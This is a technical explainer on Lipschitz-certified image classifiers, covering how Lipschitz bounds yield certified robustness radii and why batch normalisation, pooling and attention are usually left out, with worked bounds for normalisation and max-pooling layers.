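# Building blocks of Lipschitz-certified networks, and why pooling, batch normalisation and attention are left out

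## How a Lipschitz bound certifies a prediction

A Lipschitz-certified network is a neural network, usually an image classifier, with a known limit on how fast its outputs can change as its input changes. Given that limit, one run of the network on an image yields both a prediction and a proof that no sufficiently small change to the image can alter the prediction. Most of these networks consist of convolutions, dense layers, skip connections and an unusual activation function. They tend to lack three modules that are standard in other image classifiers: pooling, which summarises neighbouring positions by their average or maximum; batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using statistics gathered during training; and attention, which mixes distant positions with weights that depend on the input. These modules are left out because of how the proof works and what it requires of each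 layer.

A proof is needed because of adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker chooses to make the classifier wrong. Battista Biggio and colleagues described them in 2013, and Christian Szegedy and colleagues found them independently in deep image classifiers soon after. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, notes that random noise of the same size rarely does any harm. Ordinary testing therefore misses the problem. A proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, while defences without one have a poor record. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) reports that many of the defences accepted at one machine learning conference in 2018 were found to be inadequate soon after acceptance.

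### From a bound to a radius

A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Write F(x) for the list of scores at input x. The Lipschitz constant of F is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs, where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm). It is the largest factor by which F can stretch the distance between two inputs. A Lipschitz bound is any number guaranteed to be at least that large, and a bound is all the proof needs. The constant belongs to the scores. The predicted label jumps at a decision boundary, so it has no finite constant of its own.

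The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer, Wx + b, is the spectral norm of W, which is its largest singular value. The bias b has no effect because it cancels when one output is subtracted from another. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along certain perpendicular directions. For example, a matrix that triples lengths in one direction and halves them in the perpendicular direction has a spectral norm of 3. Software usually estimates the spectral norm with an iterative procedure called the power method.

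The other ingredient is the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score. Tsuzuku and colleagues combined the two as follows. Suppose that a perturbation δ shifts the input. The list of scores then moves by at most L‖δ‖. Take the predicted class and any one rival, and call the changes in their scores a and b. These are two coordinates of the same movement, so a² + b² cannot exceed (L‖δ‖)². The rival gains most if the predicted score falls while its own score rises, a gain of |a| + |b|. For a fixed a² + b², that sum is largest when both changes have the same size, L‖δ‖/√2 each, and it then equals √2·L‖δ‖. Every rival starts at least one margin behind, so none can catch up as long as

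‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 · L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. For a margin of 1, the radius is 0.707 when L = 1 and 0.071 when L = 10.

Papers on small colour images mostly test at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.141. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) already called it the common choice for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and for the larger Tiny-ImageNet. The denominator is 255 because image files store colour values from 0 to 255, while networks usually take them as inputs scaled from 0 to 1. Within this radius, an attacker can change a single colour value by 36 steps, or 1,296 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by one step each. At L = 1, certifying this radius requires a margin of 0.2. The larger radii of 72/255 and 108/255, which also appear in the literature, require margins of 0.4 and 0.6.

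Neither the margin nor L means much alone. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction. The margins shrink by the same factor, and robustness does not change. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary 56-layer residual network has a margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image. That margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which by the formula requires a margin of only 0.34.

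The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the perturbation moves the two scores by equal amounts in opposite directions. Bounding the difference between the scores directly often gives a better result. If the last layer is linear, with one row of weights per class, the difference between the scores of the predicted class y and a rival i has a Lipschitz bound equal to the bound of everything before that layer times ‖w_y − w_i‖, the distance between the two rows. This is never more than √2 times the bound obtained with the layer's spectral norm, and it is smaller for classes with similar rows. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this version in their experiments, and Leino and colleagues give a general form with a separate constant for each pair of classes.

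A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A network that confidently misclassifies a cat as a dog may have a large certified radius around that mistake. The usual metric is therefore certified robust accuracy (CRA), also called verified robust accuracy, which is the share of test examples that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at a stated radius. CRA is a lower bound on true robust accuracy (RA), since the certified radius may be smaller than the real distance to the decision boundary. Accuracy under attack (ERA) is an upper bound because the attack may miss a perturbation that changes the prediction. *LiST* (2026) writes this as CRA ≤ RA ≤ ERA.

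The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be wide. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, Leino and colleagues' certified network classified 77.0% of the test images correctly without an attack and 69.2% under attack, and it certified 58.4%. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between 58.4% and 69.2%. An ordinary network of the same design scored 85.7% on clean images and 31.9% under attack, with a CRA of zero.

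L is fixed once training ends, so it needs computing only once. Certifying a new image then takes one forward pass and a subtraction. The certificate relies on the software computing L correctly, which some published certifiers failed to do. Randomized smoothing, the main rival method, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. It works with any network and has often certified more images, but its guarantee is probabilistic, typically with a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. It is also slow. Leino and colleagues needed over ten hours to certify the CIFAR-10 test set with it, compared with under half a second with a Lipschitz bound.

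### Building the bound from layers

The certificate holds for any valid L, so the difficulty lies in finding a small one. Computing the exact constant is out of the question for networks of useful size. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved the problem NP-hard even for two layers with ReLU, the common activation that sets negative values to zero. Practitioners instead bound each layer and combine the results. Three rules cover nearly every architecture. For functions f and g with constants of at most L₁ and L₂:

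- Composition, f after g, has a constant of at most L₁ · L₂, because f can stretch again whatever g has already stretched.
- Addition, f + g, has a constant of at most L₁ + L₂, by the triangle inequality.
- Concatenation, which places the outputs of f and g side by side, has a constant of at most √(L₁² + L₂²), by Pythagoras.

With constants of 3 and 4, the three bounds are 12, 7 and 5.

For a plain stack of layers, only the composition rule matters. ReLU and most other common activations have a constant of 1, so the bound for the whole network is the product of the spectral norms of its linear layers. Essentially every method in the field certifies with this product bound. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, brings in the addition rule, which gives the block x + g(x) a constant of at most 1 + L_g. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan,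 2026) extends this to any network without loops by multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and adding up the results. The sum can grow quickly. Ten successive residual blocks, each with a branch of constant 1, contain 1,024 paths and so have a bound of 1,024, even if the network never increases the distance between two inputs by anywhere near that factor.

Designers keep the factors small in one of two ways. With Lipschitz regularisation, they compute the layer bounds during training and penalise large ones through the loss. With a Lipschitz constraint, they build or update the weights so that every layer is 1-Lipschitz throughout training, meaning it never increases the distance between two inputs. The product bound is then 1, whatever the network's depth.

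### Why the product bound is usually loose

The product of the layer constants equals the network's constant only if the direction each layer stretches most is mapped onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Ordinary networks are far from meeting this condition. For example, if one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, the two together leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, while the product bound is 100.

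An activation between two layers could in principle turn the direction the first layer stretches most into the one the next layer stretches most, but Scaman and Virmaux show that its ability to do so is limited. An activation such as ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, and it can only preserve or shrink a small change in that coordinate. They analyse an idealised case in which each layer has one dominant direction, unrelated to those of neighbouring layers. In a wide network, each activation then preserves at most about 1/π of the stretching counted in the product bound. Five linear layers have four activations between them, so the bound is at least π⁴, or about 97, times too high. Real layers have several strong directions and are not independent of one another, so this analysis illustrates why the product bound is loose more than it predicts how loose it will be for a real network.

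They also measured the gap on small trained ReLU networks with two-dimensional inputs, where a grid search comes very close to the true constant. At four layers, the product bound was 33 and the grid search gave 6.6. At ten layers, the bound was 19,248 and the search gave 17.1. The network became less than three times as steep, while the bound went from five times too high to more than a thousand times too high. For AlexNet, an early image-recognition network of ordinary design, the bound was 36 million, so a margin of 100 would certify a radius of about two millionths.

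Training can make product bounds usable for certification. Tsuzuku and colleagues include the bound in the loss. Before computing the loss, they add √2·c·L to every score except that of the correct class, where c is the radius they want to certify and L is the product bound. The loss stays high until the correct class leads by enough to certify radius c. Training can lower the loss by raising the margins or lowering L, so weights that make the bound needlessly high are penalised.

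They then compared networks trained with and without this change, using a small design with two convolutional and two dense layers. The bound was about 39.9 times the estimated Lipschitz constant in the ordinary network and 1.42 times in the network trained with the bound in the loss. They estimated the constant from the steepest gradient they found near the data, at 100 randomly perturbed copies of each point. This search can miss steeper gradients, so the estimate can be too low but not too high, and the true ratios are if anything lower. The median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, which is larger than the median perturbation an attack needed to fool the ordinary network, 0.97.

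In the same experiment, nearly all the slack in the ordinary network came from multiplying the layers' bounds together. A certificate needs only a bound on how steep the network is near the image in question, but using a single global constant for all inputs added little slack, because that constant was only 1.13 times the local ones, by the same kind of estimate. Leino and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that whenever local constants suffice to certify a finite set of points, some other function classifies those points in the same way and certifies them all with one global constant. They concede that training may not find such a function.

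It is less certain how well training with the bound works for larger networks. Tsuzuku and colleagues also trained a 16-layer residual network on photographs of house numbers, and certified a radius above 0.029 for more than half of the test images. This radius is small, but larger than the 0.01 they had asked for in training. Leino and colleagues, who train with a different loss built on the same bound, searched for the steepest slope of their networks and compared it with the product bound. The steepest slope they found was 83% of the bound on MNIST (handwritten digits), about 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet. On Tiny-ImageNet, the hardest of the three, the bound may therefore be about twice as large as necessary, which would halve every certified radius. In a network trained without it, the bound is too large by a factor of a thousand. On CIFAR-10, they calculated that a perfectly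 tight bound could raise CRA from 58% to about 64%.

### Two tests for a module

These results give a designer two questions to ask about any module before it goes into a certified network:

1. Does it have a finite Lipschitz constant that one can compute?
2. Does it keep the product bound tight?

If a module fails the first test, the proof fails, because one infinite factor makes the whole product infinite. The second test concerns how good the certificates are. Any module with a finite constant K can be made 1-Lipschitz by dividing its output by K, so a valid certificate is easy to obtain. But if the module stretches by K only in rare directions, or only for inputs that never occur together with the next layer's worst case, the division shrinks everything else unnecessarily and reduces the margins. These small losses multiply, so if a module's bound is 10% too high, using the module twelve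 times in sequence makes the overall bound about 3 times too high.

A component can pass one test and fail the other. ReLU passes the first with a constant of exactly 1, but certified networks have almost entirely replaced it with activations that do not shrink the gradient during backpropagation. Square orthogonal layers, which are linear layers whose singular values all equal 1, pass both. Because they preserve every distance, they have no most-stretched direction that could be misaligned with the next layer's, so the product bound is exact for a stack of them.

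*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023), a much-used account of the design space, states that certified networks rarely use pooling, batch normalisation or attention because these modules have either loose Lipschitz bounds or none at all. These reasons correspond to the two tests, but a missing bound is a much stronger reason than a loose one. A module without a bound can't be used until someone redesigns it, whereas looseness is a matter of degree, and the experiments above show how much training can reduce it. The paper gives the missing bound as the reason for leaving out attention, but doesn't specify which reason applies to pooling and batch normalisation, or how strongly.

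Pooling is no longer always left out. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes a 1-Lipschitz architecture that has a pooling layer but no convolutions. The architecture scales to between one and two billion parameters and improves certified robust accuracy (CRA) on ImageNet by up to 8% at a radius of 1 over earlier Lipschitz networks.

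## Batch normalisation and what replaces it

Hu and colleagues leave open whether batch normalisation has a loose Lipschitz bound or none. The answer depends on the mode in which the layer runs. For each channel i, the layer computes

y_i = γ_i · (x_i − μ_i) / √(σ_i² + ε) + β_i,

where μ_i and σ_i² are a mean and a variance, γ_i and β_i are a learned scale and shift, and ε is a small constant, often 10⁻⁵, that prevents division by zero. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch, meaning the group of images that the network processes together. The layer also keeps running averages of both. At inference, when the trained network is in use, it applies these stored averages to every input.

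### At inference: a fixed rescaling

With stored statistics, everything in the formula except x_i is a constant. The layer multiplies each channel by its own fixed factor and adds a fixed shift, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest factor:

max_i |γ_i| / √(σ_i² + ε).

Tsuzuku and colleagues use this value in their certificates. At inference, batch normalisation passes the first test for a module because its Lipschitz constant is finite and easy to compute.

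Batch normalisation can have a large Lipschitz constant. A channel with a variance of 0.01 has a standard deviation of 0.1, so with γ = 1 the layer multiplies it by 10. The layer's constant is the largest of its channels' factors, so one such channel among hundreds makes it at least 10. Ten layers with a constant of 10 contribute 10¹⁰ to the product bound, and a margin of 1 then certifies a radius of about 7 × 10⁻¹¹.

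Much of this may come from bounding the layer separately from the one before it. Suppose a linear layer has the weight matrix diag(1, 0.1), which keeps the first coordinate and shrinks the second tenfold. If both inputs have a standard deviation of 1, the outputs have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and batch normalisation multiplies them by 1 and 10. The two layers together leave every input unchanged, so their joint Lipschitz constant is 1. Bounding them separately gives constants of 1 and 10, with a product of 10.

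Two linear operations in a row are a single linear operation, so a designer can merge the normalisation into the preceding convolution or dense layer and compute one spectral norm for the pair. Tsuzuku and colleagues recommend this, and it also avoids a problem they found when running the power method on a batch normalisation layer alone during training. The estimate settled on one channel and stayed there even if another channel's factor later became larger, and it was then too low to be a valid bound. They fixed this by adding a little noise to the vector at each step.

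Merging the layers helps if the variance is small because the weights are small, but not if the data themselves vary little in some direction. With the identity as the weight matrix and inputs whose standard deviations are 1 and 0.1, the joint constant is still 10, because the merged layer does stretch the second direction tenfold. Natural images have many directions like this, since fine detail varies much less than broad areas of light and dark, and an attacker can put the whole perturbation in those directions.

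Redundant channels also raise the joint Lipschitz constant. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, normalisation with γ = 1 rescales every row of the preceding weight matrix to length 1. The merged matrix has a spectral norm of 1 if its rows are orthogonal, but 8 if it consists of 64 identical rows.

The maximum in the formula is also easy to get wrong. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (Than, 2025) gives the constant as the Euclidean norm of the factors instead of the largest factor. This is still a valid upper bound, but for 64 channels with equal factors it is eight times the true constant.

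### During training: a function of the whole batch

With batch statistics, changing one image changes the mean and variance, and so changes the outputs for all the other images. The layer is therefore a nonlinear function of the whole batch, and its Lipschitz constant has to be worked out with the batch treated as one long input. Roulet and Harchaoui (2020) do this in *An Elementary Approach to Convergence Guarantees of Optimization Algorithms for Deep Networks* by leaving out γ and β and splitting the layer into two steps. The first step, subtracting the mean, is an orthogonal projection and never increases a distance, so only the second step, the division, can increase one.

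If ε = 0, the division has no finite Lipschitz constant. When a batch has two images whose values in some channel are t and −t, with t positive, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is t, so the outputs are 1 and −1, however small t is. Swapping the two inputs swaps the outputs, so the inputs move a distance of 2√2·t and the outputs move 2√2. The ratio of these distances is 1/t, which grows without limit as t approaches zero.

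A positive ε makes the Lipschitz constant finite. Roulet and Harchaoui prove a bound of 2/√ε, or about 632 at ε = 10⁻⁵, but the exact value is 1/√ε, or about 316. For one channel with variance σ² across the batch, the layer multiplies a small change perpendicular to the vector of centered values by 1/√(σ² + ε). It multiplies a change along that vector by less, because such a change also alters the variance by which the layer divides. The factor therefore never exceeds 1/√ε, and it approaches this value as the variance goes to zero.

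A large ε would limit the Lipschitz constant, but the layer would no longer bring weak signals up to a standard size, which is much of its purpose. At ε = 1, the division is 1-Lipschitz in both modes and only shrinks signals, so a channel with a variance of 0.01 passes through almost unchanged.

Batch normalisation's training mode does not directly affect a certificate, because a certified network should run with stored statistics. If a network is left in training mode by mistake, its prediction for an image depends on the other images in the batch, so a certificate for a single image no longer holds. The mode does matter when the training loss includes the Lipschitz bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues computed this term from the running averages even during training, and found that it still controlled the Lipschitz constant.

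### How normalisation cancels a constraint on the weights

Constraining only the weights does not limit the sensitivity of a network that keeps batch normalisation, because the normalisation undoes the constraint. If the weights of a convolution are halved, its spectral norm and the standard deviation of its outputs also halve. The normalisation that follows then divides by a number half as large, which doubles its scaling factor. Apart from the effect of ε, the two layers together compute the same function as before, so the network is as sensitive as it was.

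Tsuzuku and colleagues' experiment on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) is consistent with this. They trained the same 16-layer wide residual network, which contains batch normalisation, in four ways. Weight decay penalises large weights. Parseval networks push each weight matrix towards orthogonality. Spectral norm regularisation penalises the largest singular value of each matrix. Their own method, Lipschitz-margin training, includes the factors from batch normalisation in the bound used in the loss. The table shows accuracy in per cent, rounded to one decimal, on clean images and under an attack at three perturbation sizes.

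| Perturbation size | Lipschitz-margin training | Weight decay | Spectral norm regularisation | Parseval network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 96.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| 0.2 | 86.9 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 71.4 |
| 0.5 | 55.1 | 21.0 | 20.4 | 17.9 |
| 1.0 | 17.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The two methods that control the spectral norms of the weights did no better overall than plain weight decay. Lipschitz-margin training lowered clean accuracy by about two points but more than doubled accuracy under attack at a perturbation size of 0.5. Its median certified radius was above 0.029, larger than that of any of the other three methods. The experiment cannot separate the effect of regularising the normalisation layers from that of enlarging the margins, because Lipschitz-margin training does both. Tsuzuku and colleagues name both differences.

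Even when the loss included the normalisation layers, the certificates remained small. In a further run, Tsuzuku and colleagues changed how the network reduces resolution and set a target radius of 0.1. The median certified radius rose above 0.08, a little over half of the 36/255 at which later work usually tests, but clean accuracy fell to 86%.

### Capping the layer's constant

The obvious remedy is to constrain the normalisation layer as well. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, do this with a projection. After every training step, they compute the layer's Lipschitz constant from the formula above. If it exceeds a chosen limit λ, they scale down all the layer's γ values until the constant equals λ. They use a moving average of the variance because estimates from single batches are too noisy. They apply the same limit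 to every convolutional and dense layer, so a plain network of d layers has a constant of at most λᵈ.

They aimed to improve accuracy on new images, not to certify networks, and chose λ for accuracy. Their results show how useful batch normalisation is in a constrained network. On CIFAR-10, a 19-layer convolutional network without residual connections reached 88.4% with no regularisation, 89.0% with the constraint alone, 90.5% with batch normalisation alone and 93.3% with both. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the corresponding accuracies were 56.1%, 57.5%, 64.2% and 70.2%. Removing batch normalisation from the constrained network therefore lowers accuracy by about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and nearly 13 on CIFAR-100. These are clean accuracies at Lipschitz limits that need not give useful certificates, so a certified network might not gain as much.

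A certificate works best when the Lipschitz constant is limited to 1. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) tried to impose this limit on batch normalisation by dividing its output by its Lipschitz constant. They wanted networks whose gradients change slowly from one input to the next, and had already divided the weights of each convolutional and dense layer by their spectral norm. With batch normalisation limited as well, the networks tended to diverge or failed to train at all. The researchers concluded that training needs the scale that batch normalisation introduces.

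A likely explanation is that dividing by the spectral norm sets the largest singular value to 1, but the others may be much smaller. A large square matrix with independent random entries stretches some directions about twice as much as a typical one, so after division by its spectral norm it shrinks a typical input by half. Ten such layers shrink it about a thousandfold, and activations such as ReLU shrink it further. Ordinary batch normalisation restores the signal after each layer, but a version that may not stretch anything cannot. If this is the reason, the failure concerns networks whose other layers shrink their inputs, and it need not occur with orthogonal layers.

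Srinivas and colleagues' solution was γ-Lipschitz batch normalisation, where γ is a cap on the layer's Lipschitz constant. Their version omits the learned scale that γ usually denotes. If the layer's constant exceeds the cap, they scale the output down so that the constant equals the cap. Each layer learns its own cap, which is at least 1, and the loss penalises the sum of the logarithms of the caps. This sum is the logarithm of the caps' product, so the penalty acts on the normalisation layers' contribution to the product bound but avoids the enormous values that the product itself could take.

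There are two ways to implement such a cap, and the paper treats them as equivalent, although they differ when channels have different variances. Suppose two channels have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, so their uncapped factors are 1 and 100, and the cap is 10. The paper's formula rescales the whole output, giving factors of 0.1 and 10, so the second channel's low variance shrinks the first channel's factor tenfold. Raising any standard deviation below 0.1 to 0.1 instead gives factors of 1 and 10. Both methods give a Lipschitz constant of 10, but only the second leaves the first channel's factor unchanged. Gouk and colleagues' projection rescales the whole layer, so it has the same drawback as the paper's formula.

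The capped layer did not by itself make the network robust. On CIFAR-100, an 18-layer residual network with capped normalisation, spectrally normalised weights and penalised curvature was 17.7% accurate under an attack of size 0.2, compared with 16.1% for a standard network. The average gradient of its loss was slightly larger, at 22.0 compared with 19.7. Accuracy under attack rose to 42.7% only when Srinivas and colleagues added a direct penalty on the size of the gradient. A finite cap makes a certificate possible in principle, but 20 layers with caps of 2 still multiply the Lipschitz bound by about a million.

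### Exponential growth with orthogonal weights

When batch normalisation layers compute their statistics from their input, a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth even if the weights are orthogonal and so do not shrink the signal. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a network that alternates orthogonal weight matrices with normalisation and has no other nonlinearity. For every depth m, some choice of orthogonal weights makes the Lipschitz constant at least C·e^(cm), where C and c are positive numbers that do not depend on m. The growth therefore cannot come from the weights or from an activation function.

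The proof depends on the rank of the input batch, written as a matrix with one row per image and one column per feature. In the version that Soleymani and colleagues analyse, normalisation divides each column by its length. They leave out the subtraction of the mean for simplicity and extend the result to the full layer separately. A matrix is rank-deficient if at least one of its columns is a linear combination of the others. Each layer multiplies the batch by an orthogonal matrix and rescales the columns, so a rank-deficient batch stays rank-deficient at every depth. A full-rank batch extremely close to it can move away from rank deficiency layer by layer until its columns point in clearly different directions, which leaves the two batches a fixed distance apart.

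A case with two columns shows the growth. Let both columns have length 1, with a tiny angle θ between them. An orthogonal matrix that rotates by 30 degrees mixes them into one column of length about 1.37 and another of length about 0.37. Normalisation then scales both back to length 1, which enlarges the short column's deviation from the shared direction, and the angle between the columns becomes 2θ. Repeating the same layer doubles the angle again, so 20 layers turn a difference of one millionth into a difference of about 1. Columns that start exactly parallel stay parallel.

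Soleymani and colleagues also show that this can cause a wrong prediction. With a suitable linear classifier on top of the same network, there is an input whose margin does not depend on depth, but whose class can be changed by a perturbation whose size shrinks exponentially as depth grows.

The theorem concerns worst cases, and an experiment in the same paper shows how unusual these are. The weights of a network with two features were chosen layer by layer to separate the columns as quickly as possible. The distance between the constructed pair of inputs grew exponentially with depth, as predicted. For random pairs of nearby inputs in the same network, the median and 95th percentile of the stretch stayed almost flat, so random testing would have missed the instability. A certificate must also cover the constructed pair, so the results for random pairs don't help establish a bound. However,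 the theorem does not show that training produces such weights.

Soleymani and colleagues looked for the mechanism in trained networks by adding different kinds of noise to images. They treated each image as a matrix and noted that most of its energy lies in a few singular components. Some of the noise was independent across pixels, rows or columns, which introduces new singular directions. The rest changed only the image's existing singular values. At equal energy, noise in new directions reduced the accuracy, confidence and margins of a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 much more than noise within the existing ones. Small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing behaved the same way. This agrees with the prediction, but all these networks contained batch normalisation, so the comparison does not show that normalisation is the cause. A network without it might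 also tolerate noise within an image's existing directions better than noise that adds new ones.

The theorem does not apply to a network with frozen statistics, because its normalisation layers are fixed linear maps whose divisors do not change with the input. The bound for such a network may still be enormous because the stored standard deviations are small. The theorem is more relevant to layers that still compute statistics from the input at inference, such as instance normalisation, which normalises each channel over the positions within a single image. If the rows of the matrix stand for positions instead of images, the same algebra describes instance normalisation between convolutions that act on one position at a time.

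Than concludes that normalisation layers can reduce the Lipschitz constant exponentially with their number. This does not contradict the result of Soleymani and colleagues, because Than assumes that the variances are large, so each layer divides by a number above 1 and shrinks its input. Soleymani and colleagues construct inputs for which some divisors are small. Than's reduction is also relative to the same weights without normalisation. If a variance is large because the preceding weights are large, the normalisation only offsets the stretching those weights added.

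### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation, which is standard in transformers, uses the mean and variance of all the features of one input. It has no separate inference mode with stored statistics that would make it linear. Than shows that, ignoring the learned scale, its stretch near an input whose features have variance σ² is at most 1/√(σ² + ε). Over all inputs, the constant is 1/√ε, or about 316 at ε = 10⁻⁵. This is the same as for batch normalisation in training mode, because the formula is the same with features in place of images. Without ε there is no finite constant.

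The layer comes close to this value only when all the features are nearly equal. It hardly stretches a typical input with a variance of about 1. But a global bound has to allow for the worst input, so two such layers in sequence multiply the bound by 100,000. A smaller constant would require proof that no input within the certified radius brings the variance near zero at any layer. Group normalisation, which normalises several groups of features separately, has the same constant as layer normalisation because the groups do not overlap.

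### Centering, biases and initialisation

Batch normalisation centres the signal, divides it to set its scale, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Only the division and the learned scale can stretch distances. A certified network can therefore keep the centring and the shift, but must control the scale another way.

Layer centering, one of the two main forms of centering without division, subtracts the mean of an input's features from each feature. This is an orthogonal projection, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 for every input, without any ε. It isn't an orthogonal layer, however, because it removes the direction in which all features change by the same amount. The layer loses any information in that direction, along with that component of the gradient.

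Batch centering subtracts the mean of each channel over the batch during training and a stored mean at inference. Subtracting a stored mean is the same as adding a fixed bias, so the layer then preserves every distance and does not change the network's Lipschitz bound. Images in a batch still affect one another during training, but only weakly. In a batch of 128, raising one image's value by 1 raises its centered value by 127/128 and lowers each of the others by 1/128. Batch centering does not divide by the standard deviation, so a small variance cannot magnify these changes.

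CenterNorm, a form of layer centering from the image transformer LipsFormer, multiplies the centered features by D/(D − 1), where D is the number of features, and adds a learned scale and shift. Its Lipschitz constant is D/(D − 1) times the largest absolute value of the learned scale. With 96 features and a scale of 1, the constant is 1.0105, and 24 such layers in sequence raise the product bound by 29%. In a network meant for certification, it is simpler to drop the extra factor and limit the learned scale to 1.

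Biases provide the learned shift, and they cost nothing in a robustness certificate because they do not affect the Lipschitz constant.

Controlling scale without batch normalisation is harder, and depends mostly on the choice of linear layer. Béthune, Masséna and colleagues (2023), in *DP-SGD WITHOUT CLIPPING*, study Lipschitz networks for private training, which limits how much any one training example can influence a model. They bound the gradient with respect to the weights in a network of D layers, each with Lipschitz constant K. For K below 1, the part of the bound that depends on the input shrinks like Kᴰ, so the output hardly depends on the input and training is nearly impossible. For K above 1, the bound grows like Kᴰ. Only K = 1 avoids both problems. But even a layer with a constant of 1 can shrink almost every input, as a random matrix does after division by its spectral norm.

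Orthogonal layers avoid this. If the linear layers are square and orthogonal, there are no biases, and the activation only reorders values, as MaxMin does, then every layer's output has the same length as the input image, and a normalisation layer has nothing to restore. This is probably the main reason certified networks can do without batch normalisation, while the networks of Srinivas and colleagues could not. Gouk and colleagues' figures are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy a certified network loses without it, because they come from ReLU networks whose layers may shrink their inputs. The figures also do not separate the benefit of centering from that of division.

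The software library that Béthune and colleagues published with their paper follows this approach. It leaves out batch normalisation, partly for privacy, because the running averages could leak information about the training images. Their example network for handwritten digits has two convolutional and two dense layers, with activations that sort pairs of values. The convolutions start from orthogonal weights and have no biases. Leaving out biases is sensible for private training, because large biases loosen the bound on the gradients, but this reason doesn't apply to a designer who only wants robustness certificates.

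Without normalisation, a deep network depends on its initialisation to pass a usable signal from the first training step. An orthogonal initialisation achieves this by setting every singular value to 1. A convolution can also start as the identity, with a kernel that copies the central pixel of each channel. Layers that are orthogonal by construction stay orthogonal during training, so initialisation only chooses their starting point. If training merely penalises the spectral norm or divides the weights by it, the smaller singular values can drift towards zero, and the signal then fades with depth even if the network started out orthogonal.

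## Pooling and downsampling

Pooling meets the first of the two requirements for a module because every common form has a finite Lipschitz constant. This constant depends only on the size and spacing of the windows, so a designer knows it before training starts. The objections are that pooling loses information and that its bound is often loose when windows overlap.

A pooling layer slides a square window over each channel of a feature map and replaces the values inside it with one number, usually their maximum or average. The stride is the number of positions the window moves at each step. A 2×2 window with a stride of 2 divides the map into separate blocks and halves its height and width. A 3×3 window with a stride of 2 also roughly halves the height and width, but neighbouring windows share a row or column of values.

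### Lipschitz constants of max and average pooling

Max pooling over non-overlapping windows has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the Euclidean norm. If no value in a window changes by more than d, the window's maximum cannot change by more than d. The largest single change is at most the Euclidean length of all the changes in the window, so the maximum also changes by at most that length. Since each input value belongs to at most one window, the squared changes of all the outputs add up to at most the squared length of the perturbation.

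When windows overlap, the same sum counts an input value once for every window that contains it. Tsuzuku and colleagues state a general theorem that if a layer applies functions with constants of at most L to overlapping parts of its input, and no value belongs to more than n parts, the layer's constant is at most √n · L. For k×k windows with stride s, n is ⌈k/s⌉², where the brackets mean rounding up. A 3×3 window gives n = 9 and a bound of 3 at stride 1, and n = 4 and a bound of 2 at stride 2. On very small maps, n can be lower. A 3×3 window fits into a 4×4 map at only four positions, so n is 4 even at stride 1.

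Max pooling reaches this bound for a black image and a copy in which one pixel, away from the edges, has the value 1. The two images are a distance of 1 apart. With 3×3 windows and stride 1, nine windows contain the bright pixel, so nine outputs change from 0 to 1 and the outputs are √9 = 3 apart. With stride 2, a bright pixel where four windows overlap changes four outputs, so the outputs are √4 = 2 apart.

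Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, give √n as the exact constant of max pooling and note that the literature sometimes overlooks the effect of overlap between windows. Gouk and colleagues, for instance, give max pooling a constant of 1 in every p-norm, with no condition on the windows. *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (2020) also gives 1, from an inequality that covers a single window. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) includes the missing condition that the stride equals the window size. A program that uses a constant of 1 for a 3×3, stride-1 max pool reports certified radii up to three times too large.

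The Lipschitz bound for max pooling also depends on the norm. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) proves a bound of n^(1/p) in the ℓp norm, where n is the largest number of windows that share an input value. For 3×3 windows at stride 1, n is 9, so the bound is 9 in ℓ1, 3 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞. Max pooling is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ even when windows overlap, because this norm measures a perturbation by its largest change to any single value, and no maximum can change by more than that.

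Overlapping max pools can also make the product bound loose. Two 3×3 max pools in a row, both with stride 1, compute the maximum over 5×5 windows. By the formula, their joint constant is 5, but multiplying their separate constants gives 9. For three in a row, the true constant is 7 and the product is 27.

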